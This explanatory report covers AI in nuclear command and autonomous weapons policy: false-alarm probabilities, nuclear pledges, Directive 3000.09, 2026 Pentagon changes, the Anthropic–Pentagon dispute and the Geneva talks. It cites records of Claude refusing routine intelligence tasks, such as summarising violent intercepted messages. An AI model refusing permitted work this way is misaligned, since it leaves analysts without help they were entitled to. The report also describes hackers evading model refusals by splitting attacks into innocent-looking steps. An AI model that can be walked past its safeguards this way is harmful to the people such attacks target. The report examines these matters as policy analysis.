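The BBC writes that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack, and Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted". Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, thinks much less depended on Petrov. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, and officers at three higher command centres could still assess it.

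If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the country's leaders would have joined a conference call and could have sent a "preliminary command", which made the Soviet system physically able to carry out a launch order. In peacetime it could not. Chatham House also describes this command as the step that Petrov's report may have prevented. After the command, the General Staff would have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders could order a launch.

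Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents are available. His account can't rule out that frightened leaders would have ignored the procedure, but it fits what happened in other false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site, while showing it to a party official, ran the computer in training mode without warning his superiors. The computer displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

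Petrov therefore corrected the information before it reached the people who would decide. This would have mattered more in a state ready to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead explodes. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

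### The minutes left to a leader

A ballistic missile takes about 32 minutes to travel 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance between American and Russian missile fields. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away takes about 12 minutes. These figures assume the path that needs the least speed, and a flatter path is quicker. They also ignore air resistance and the time the engines burn.

The leader gets only part of that time. Suppose satellites and computers need two minutes to raise the alarm, officers need four to assess it and reach the leader, and crews need six to receive the launch order and get their missiles safely away. That leaves the leader 20 minutes to decide if the attack comes from the distant missiles, and none if it comes from the submarine. If the officers wait ten minutes for radar to confirm the alarm, the 20 minutes shrink to ten. Podvig writes that the Soviet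 Union's geography prevented its radars from detecting missiles early enough for a true launch on warning, which was one reason its planners preferred to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

### Why most alarms would be false

An alarm from a very good warning system can still be almost certainly false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and it detects 99 per cent of real attacks. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

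0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows how other evidence would change this result. All the inputs are invented.

| What the officer knows | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
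| A second, fully independent sensor of the same quality agrees | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A second sensor agrees, but one in ten of the first one's errors also fools it | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor gives an alarm, and there is time for a check that exposes nine in ten false ones | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor gives an alarm in a crisis when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

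Better detection barely helps, because even if the single sensor detected every attack, the chance that its alarm was real would still be 1 per cent. A second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons. If it is fully independent and detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. Petrov had some evidence of this kind, although the picture his crew checked came from the same satellites as the alarm.

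The last row depends on politics, which no sensor measures. Petrov told the BBC he thought the odds were 50–50. With this imaginary sensor, that would be right for someone who, before the warning, had put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. Even at the 91 per cent in the second row, a leader who "retaliated" would have about a one-in-eleven chance of starting the war.

If AI cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, an alarm would still be false 91 per cent of the time, but a crew would see one only about every 27 years and might never have learned to doubt it. Podvig says the Soviet system's poor reputation helped reduce the danger. Horowitz likewise suggests that slightly too much distrust of a good algorithm could help guard against automation bias.

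### Four jobs for AI, and one that the pledges name

Warning software could recognise a launch faster than people can, which might give a leader more time to think. But Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and that an enemy might hack it or feed it false signals. Although a military can count false alarms in peacetime, it cannot measure how many real attacks the software would catch.

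In *planning*, software could estimate which forces would survive an attack, match weapons to targets and rank the possible responses. In *communication*, it could carry orders to the crews. Part of this is already automatic. Horowitz writes that a person had to activate the American emergency message system, which then delivered the launch order by itself. Automation at this stage carries out a decision someone has made, unless the message is forged or garbled.

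At *launch*, software would decide to fire. The closest precedent is Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", a Soviet system built to get a launch order through even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic version in the 1980s, but Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never worked that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

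A promise that only a person will order a launch covers just this last job. Even if a president keeps that promise, software could still decide which alarms reach her, combine the radar's lack of detections with other data into a single score, list the largest retaliation first and start a countdown. She would make the decision herself, but she might base it on a screen that shows "99 per cent" when that means only that the signal looks very much like a missile. With the figures above, the chance of an actual attack would be 1 per cent.

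### What the nuclear states have promised

The pledges differ in whether they cover how leaders are informed as well as the decision itself. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes two of them. In one, made when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision but not how the leader is informed.

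Britain and France go further, with a policy of keeping people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends this to warning and planning, though each government decides which actions are "critical". The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, similarly promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. That policy was broader than what the United States agreed with China two years later.

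In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have gone further and barred spending on any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

Horowitz's 2026 article lists China, France, Britain and the United States as having said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. That summary is looser than the US–China text supports. Russia is not on his list. Its launch-on-warning doctrine requires "reliable" data but does not specify who or what must judge the data reliable.

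### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico, Austria and four other countries proposed the resolution. It demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to voluntarily tell other states how they apply those policies. The General Assembly resolution is not legally binding.

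Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

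The reasons for these votes are less clear. At the same meeting, the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare considers the US vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook. The United States, Britain and France can hardly have objected to the principle of human control, since the United States had endorsed it and British and French policy is nearly as broad as the resolution. They more likely objected to non-nuclear states setting the terms, or to the request to publish doctrine and report on it. The resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear-armed states may not want to endorse. These explanations are inferred from the texts, and they fit the Western votes better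 than Russia's or North Korea's.

ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, another possible route to a joint commitment, ended without consensus in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

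### Who would be tempted to automate

Horowitz argues that a state's behaviour will depend mainly on how sure it is of its second-strike capability. A state that knows it could still retaliate after an attack loses little by letting people check an alarm, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. He thinks North Korea, and even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation for this reason.

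The Soviet case supports him. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were under no pressure to "use them or lose them", so their commanders could wait for explosions before retaliating.

The United States fits this pattern less well. Its missile submarines are very hard to find, but its land-based missiles are easy to find, so it has long kept the option of launching those on warning. Confidence in the force as a whole does not remove the pressure to launch the vulnerable part quickly.

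Doubt about a second strike does not easily explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons either. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, yet in 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear weapon. Horowitz plausibly attributes Russian interest in such systems to weakness in conventional forces, which makes Russia rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also argues that autocrats who fear soldiers might disobey a launch order have a reason to replace them with software, however safe their missiles are from attack.

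AI could also undermine the confidence the argument depends on. Drones might track mobile launchers, and seabed sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical, because a launcher can move before the weapon arrives and communication under water is difficult. But he stresses that states act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thought its submarines could be detected might automate as hastily as one that was right.

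One view, which Horowitz sets out at length, is that these fears are exaggerated because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so even nervous states would hold back. The general in charge of US Air Force bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for its nuclear mission. Normal accident theory, by contrast, holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for, which would put even secure and careful states at risk.

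Horowitz's argument is more useful for predicting which states might let software launch nuclear weapons than which might let it mislead their leaders. A confident state could refuse to automate launch and still buy warning and planning tools, because it thinks that having a person make the final decision makes them safe.

### What anyone could check

Horowitz proposes that nuclear states agree to keep people in control of launch decisions, but he expects the least secure states to be the least willing to sign. He also notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. States may even want to exaggerate their systems' autonomy. One idea in the Soviet discussions of the dead hand was to tell the enemy when it was switched on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The enemy could not have told a real announcement from a bluff.

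Physical arrangements are easier to inspect than software. A visitor can see whether a bomber has a cockpit, and inspectors could confirm that warheads are stored away from their missiles, as Soviet warheads were in the early years. Separate storage would give people hours to find a mistake, whatever the software did. But the weapons might not survive a surprise attack, so separate storage would suit states with secure submarines better than those without.

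Sharing information would help especially with false alarms. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning reached a command centre in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never got to the radar's operators. Norway later changed its notification procedure. Advance launch notices give officers evidence that does not depend on their own sensors, and officers can test the notification system by checking that each notice arrives.

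Governments could publish policies that are more specific than their present pledges. They could state whether they require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an alarm before it reaches the leader, whether duty officers can see the raw data, and whether anyone is assigned to argue that the alarm is false. Other states could not prove that a government followed these rules in a crisis, though they could ask to watch an exercise. They would see an officer give the order, but not how the software chose what to show that officer.

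## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the rules of other states

Unlike the nuclear pledges, which reserve one decision for a person, the main American rule for other weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not specify any decision that a person must make. It mainly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed chance to clear up ambiguities in the original. Neither version explains which levels of judgment are appropriate.

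### What the directive requires

The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups, such as a particular formation of tanks, that an operator has selected. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group. By this test, a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for anything shaped like a propane tank is autonomous.

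The directive allows both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and much of the text explains how officials can approve an autonomous one. That procedure would serve no purpose if a person had to approve every attack.

All these weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and engineers must test them again after changing the software. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Its display must show its current state and how to switch functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the tactical director who, in 2003, ordered a Patriot launcher readied and unintentionally caused it to fire. The directive allows some risk of unintended attacks, as long as the risk is "acceptable" and the weapon still does its job.

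Most new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, the test plans and the risk to anything other than a target. In the second, officials check that the tests and training have worked and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon both times. If its algorithms, targets or setting change substantially, it must go through the process again.

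In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing and human judgment, but it removes the review in which officials would check whether anyone had followed them. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress the reason for a waiver and its expected length within 30 days, by which time the weapon may already be in use.

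The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines or systems that are not weapons. Maven probably falls under the last exclusion, because it recommends targets but does not fire at them. If so, the senior review would not have affected how staff used Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

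### The exemption for fast defence

Weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them, they target equipment rather than people, and they protect a base with people in it or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

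The exemption therefore applies where there is the least time to respond, yet it depends on an operator being able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In the earlier example of a ship facing a missile at 900 metres a second, the crew had about seven seconds to decide. An operator could press a stop button in that time but would rarely know whether to. A weapon used against faster attacks fits the purpose of the exemption better, but its supervisor can do less to control it.

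The crew may die if such a weapon waits to fire, which is a good reason to let it fire by itself but a weaker reason to skip the review, which takes place years before any missile appears. A better argument for skipping it is that navies have long experience with these defences and the ordinary rules on testing, training and legal review still apply. But testing alone did not get Patriot's misclassification problem fixed. In a review, senior officials might have insisted on a fix or accepted the risk.

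Limiting targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because some equipment, such as a fighter jet, has a pilot inside. The Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles, because that is what their screens showed.

### Testing the rule on a ship and a swarm

Two hypothetical weapons show how the directive works. One is an automatic missile defence on a crewed destroyer. The other is a swarm of 40 drones that flies into enemy territory, loses its radio link and destroys any air-defence radar it finds.

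| Question | Ship's missile defence | Radar-hunting swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator select each target? | No | No, because "radars" is a type of target |
| Can an operator stop it? | Yes, within seconds | No, once the link is gone |
| Does it defend people against a fast attack? | Yes | No |
| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, twice |
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | No |

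The ship's captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. If the Navy wanted it to fire at the launcher on shore as well, the system would no longer be only intercepting attacks, so it would need the review. A regional commander could not simply order the change.

The directive's requirements are harder for the swarm to meet, but they do not rule it out. A drone that loses its radio link may continue alone if it can finish within the area and time limits its commander set. If it cannot, it must break off. If a pilot instead selected one group of radars and the drones homed in only on those, the swarm would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

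Reviewers would also have to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, since the directive gives no number. Suppose each drone passes 100 harmless objects and mistakes one in 1,000 for a radar. Forty drones would then make about four mistaken attacks on average. To cut the chance of even one mistake to 5 per cent, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 78,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, testers would have to show the software about 234,000 harmless objects without a single error, and ideally repeat the test after each important update. Ukrainian and Russian engineers sometimes have only months before the enemy adapts, so a force fighting that kind of war would be under great pressure to call its updates insubstantial.

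Tests also could not show how the swarm would behave against an enemy swarm that American engineers had never seen. Altmann and Sauer fear that such an encounter could start a flash war.

### What changed in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. No new text seems to be public, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 version.

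The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what an update to the directive might contain. In it, the president asks for AI that respects the chain of command and for yearly reviews of the directive. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop can do. The president also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to develop standard methods for testing AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, emphasizes the testing and sees a more cautious administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Both readings fit the text, and we can't choose between them without the missing update.

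In April the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too much on AI and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war.

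The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes the present, but the disputed chapter is about the future. The reply is also true only if "AI" excludes older automatic defences such as Patriot and Aegis, which can select and strike targets autonomously.

The "AI-first" strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January mainly changed how fast the department adopts AI. It requires officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, but it allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review. It is unclear how this restriction fits with the board's power.

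The Pentagon has few people to help project teams follow its principles for responsible AI. Congress's auditors found that the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, KJZZ reports. Four of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not match the principles.

The clearest change to reviews concerns weapons that shoot down drones. Under Hegseth's memo of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials must issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*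 (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November.

Sharing test results between the military services is sensible, and slow approval can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base. But the memo speeds up the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which are the main checks on weapons exempt from senior review before they enter service. Many automatic anti-drone weapons would qualify for that exemption.

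Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Its leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the new command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

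The directive requires the second senior approval before "fielding", which it defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Trying out a weapon in combat blurs that distinction. Using a prototype against a real enemy is surely operational use, so an autonomous attack drone would need approval first, but officials might skip the approval if they called the same mission a test.

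### Anthropic's two limits

The strategy also made "any lawful use" the standard term for AI contracts. This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and the company refused.

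On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The bombing of Iran, in which American forces used Claude, began the next day. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth issued a formal finding on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

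Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that openly enforcing limits in a contract was not sabotage or subversion. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

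Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The majority's reading could also apply to other companies, since most commercial models are built to refuse some requests.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of the government. Judge Lin's ruling still stood. Anthropic said after losing that it was considering whether to seek further review.

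Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon argued that commanders must be able to count on their software for any lawful task and that a supplier should not decide which missions to support. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that sympathises with the Pentagon, cites court records of Claude refusing requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

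Those refusals support the Pentagon's worry about reliability, but they have little to do with autonomous weapons. A model that won't summarise a violent message is a nuisance to an intelligence analyst whatever the contract's terms on drones. Both sides' main arguments concern software that might fail at a critical moment, since Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong target and the Pentagon feared that it would not work at all.

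American policy permits the disputed use. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 sets out how to approve them, so "any lawful use" could include them.

### What a supplier can control

A supplier can write limits into a contract, train a model to decline some requests, or refuse to sell. But the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or alter an AI system that forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

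Training a model to refuse works only if the model can recognise the forbidden task. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 avoided refusals by dividing attacks into small, innocent-looking steps. A military could divide a task in the same way without meaning to deceive anyone. One program might use a language model to rank a list of vehicles, and another might send a drone to the first vehicle on the list. The model could not detect whether an officer had looked at the list before the drone was sent.

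Companies that make language models also have no say over most of the autonomous weapons described so far. Patriot follows programmed rules, and the drones over Zaporizhzhia apparently used image recognition on a small onboard computer. Even if the military accepts a supplier's terms, the supplier cannot ensure that an operator has enough time, training or independent information to reject a bad target.

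### How other states draw the line

Britain's policy resembles the American one. In *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it also thought real-time human supervision could sometimes hinder a weapon, as when a warship might have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, published by 72news.ru, briefly mentions a 2026 Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This brief mention is weak evidence of a policy change. The change would matter most for offensive weapons, since Britain had already left room for automatic defence.

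NATO members share principles for using AI responsibly, such as lawfulness and the ability to switch a system off, but have no common rule on autonomous weapons. Belgium's parliament called for a ban in 2018. France rejects "fully" autonomous lethal weapons but defines them as machines that could change their own rules and act outside the framework their commanders set. France permits partially autonomous weapons under human control, which could include the destroyer's missile defence and a carefully limited swarm.

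China's definition is narrower still. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. If a weapon must have all of them to be unacceptable, the radar-hunting swarm would be acceptable, because it looks for a particular kind of target and does not learn as it flies.

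The definition therefore does little to restrain China's military programmes. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater vehicles and armed ground robots. Observers cannot tell from a parade which of them choose their own targets, but China could develop weapons that do without contradicting its stated position.

Russia accepts in principle that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. In its papers for the same talks, it has argued that either a human operator or a "higher-level control system", which could be another machine, should be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. The Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia seem to fall short of even this loose standard, because they reportedly had no antenna through which a person or machine could have stopped them.

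Israel, like the United States, speaks of an appropriate level of human judgement and holds that people can exercise some of it when designing, testing and deploying a weapon. But a policy on weapons does not settle the issue in the dispute over Lavender, which is how carefully officers must check the names and buildings that software proposes.

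## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Countries apply different standards to autonomous weapons. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, for example, would not cover a radar-hunting swarm that the Pentagon would have to review twice. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have looked for a common standard under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their expert group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, but on 21 November the convention's members failed to agree to turn it into a treaty.

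### How one state can stop the rest

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single formal objection blocks a proposal. Each party chooses which protocols to join, but must join at least two. One government can therefore prevent the others from adopting a protocol that it would not have to join.

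Consensus is hard to reach even among mostly willing states. If each of 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds may be better or worse. Still, drafters have a strong reason to weaken a text until the most reluctant party will accept it. The last protocol to ban a weapon, on blinding lasers, dates from 1995.

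The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on this, using drafts by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later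 76 states supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties, but a majority carries little weight because decisions require consensus.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December 2025 draft defined autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. On 4 September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the final definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that it classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of why engineers designed it or what it mainly does. On this reading, the Patriot missile system seems to count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approves every shot, because it has an automatic mode.

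The definition covers weapons that are given a category of target and select on their own which objects in it to attack, but not weapons that attack only a specific group of targets, such as one formation, chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

Nobody objected when the chair, in den Bosch, read this out, but a chair's explanation carries less weight than the text. The December draft also allowed states to exclude certain types of system later, which could matter if navies asked to exempt their missile defences.

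Most decision-support software, including Maven and Lavender, falls outside the definition because it doesn't fire at anything. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened, however little he has checked. A treaty based on this text would not have required anyone to spend longer checking Lavender's lists or to take a new photograph of the school in Minab. But the December draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. If targeting software sent coordinates straight to a drone with nobody in between, the two together could qualify as an autonomous weapon.

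### What the drafts lost

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for states to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objects". The draft report circulated by the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, in July 2026 omitted that restriction. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked states to restore the restriction.

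Other provisions were dropped at the final session, which ran until the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons or to ethical considerations. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general.

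In September the group also removed requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These had already been missing in December, and some observers complained, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The July draft restored them, and the Red Cross called them essential. On this point the final text is weaker than July's but much the same as December's.

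A small change of word order may also matter. The December draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, Turkey and in den Bosch both referred to "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear that a human must exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked on 1 September, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that "human" apply to both words. The new order is easier to reconcile with Russia's view that a machine could exercise that control.

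The Israeli news site Ynet, relaying the Washington Post, reports a larger loss, that of an explicit requirement for a person to approve targets identified by algorithms before an attack. The December draft had no such requirement and called only for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's choices, which a commander could do before launch. Either a later draft went further or the news report overstates this clause.

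Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the agreed elements "no minor feat", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text still defines autonomous weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and affirms that compliance requires human judgement and control.

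### Whether the limits would hold at machine speed

The most useful part of the text for fast combat is the list of measures for keeping that judgement and control. The table below gives the measures from the December draft. They probably survived in some form, because they were still in the draft at the start of the last session, Human Rights Watch does not mention them among the cuts, and in den Bosch said that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control.

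| Measure in the December draft | What it would restrain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | What the machine may attack | Whether a particular object of that type is a lawful target |
| Limit the duration | How out of date the crew's information becomes | How much happens before time runs out |
| Limit the area | Where the weapon can do harm | How fast two forces in the same area react to each other |
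| Limit the number of attacks | How far an automatic exchange can grow | How high the limit is |
| Let only people significantly change the mission | A machine that widens its own task | Changes that a state calls insignificant |
| Deactivation, self-destruction or both | How long a stray weapon stays dangerous | Whether a person can stop it |

These measures set bounds within which a machine may act at any speed, without waiting for a person. They would therefore suit a ship's missile defence and would not require an army to give up drones that fly without a radio link.

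The limit on the number of attacks comes closest to the maximum price that would have stopped the Amazon spiral. Suppose two drone swarms 500 metres apart answer every strike with one 1.2 times as large, starting with a single drone. A limit of 100 attacks would stop the first side after about six minutes, and a limit of 1,000 after about ten. A headquarters could hardly intervene in either case, so engineers would have to build the limit into the software. The draft leaves the number to each state. It also doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the whole operation or to each drone, in which case a thousand drones limited to one attack each could still make a thousand attacks.

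The requirement on deactivation did not guarantee that a person could switch a weapon off. States were to ensure that people could do so in time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy or disable itself. A drone with no antenna and a timer that disabled it after 30 minutes would meet the second condition, although nobody could call it back if civilians walked into view.

The draft's prohibitions mostly restate existing law. They forbid weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot comply with humanitarian law for any other reason. States also may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. A strict reading might bar a state from releasing a swarm against an enemy swarm whose software it has not seen. However, humanitarian law regulates how the parties to a conflict fight and contains no rule against escalation.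 If two states' swarms destroyed each other over an empty sea and this started a war, neither state would necessarily have broken any of these prohibitions.

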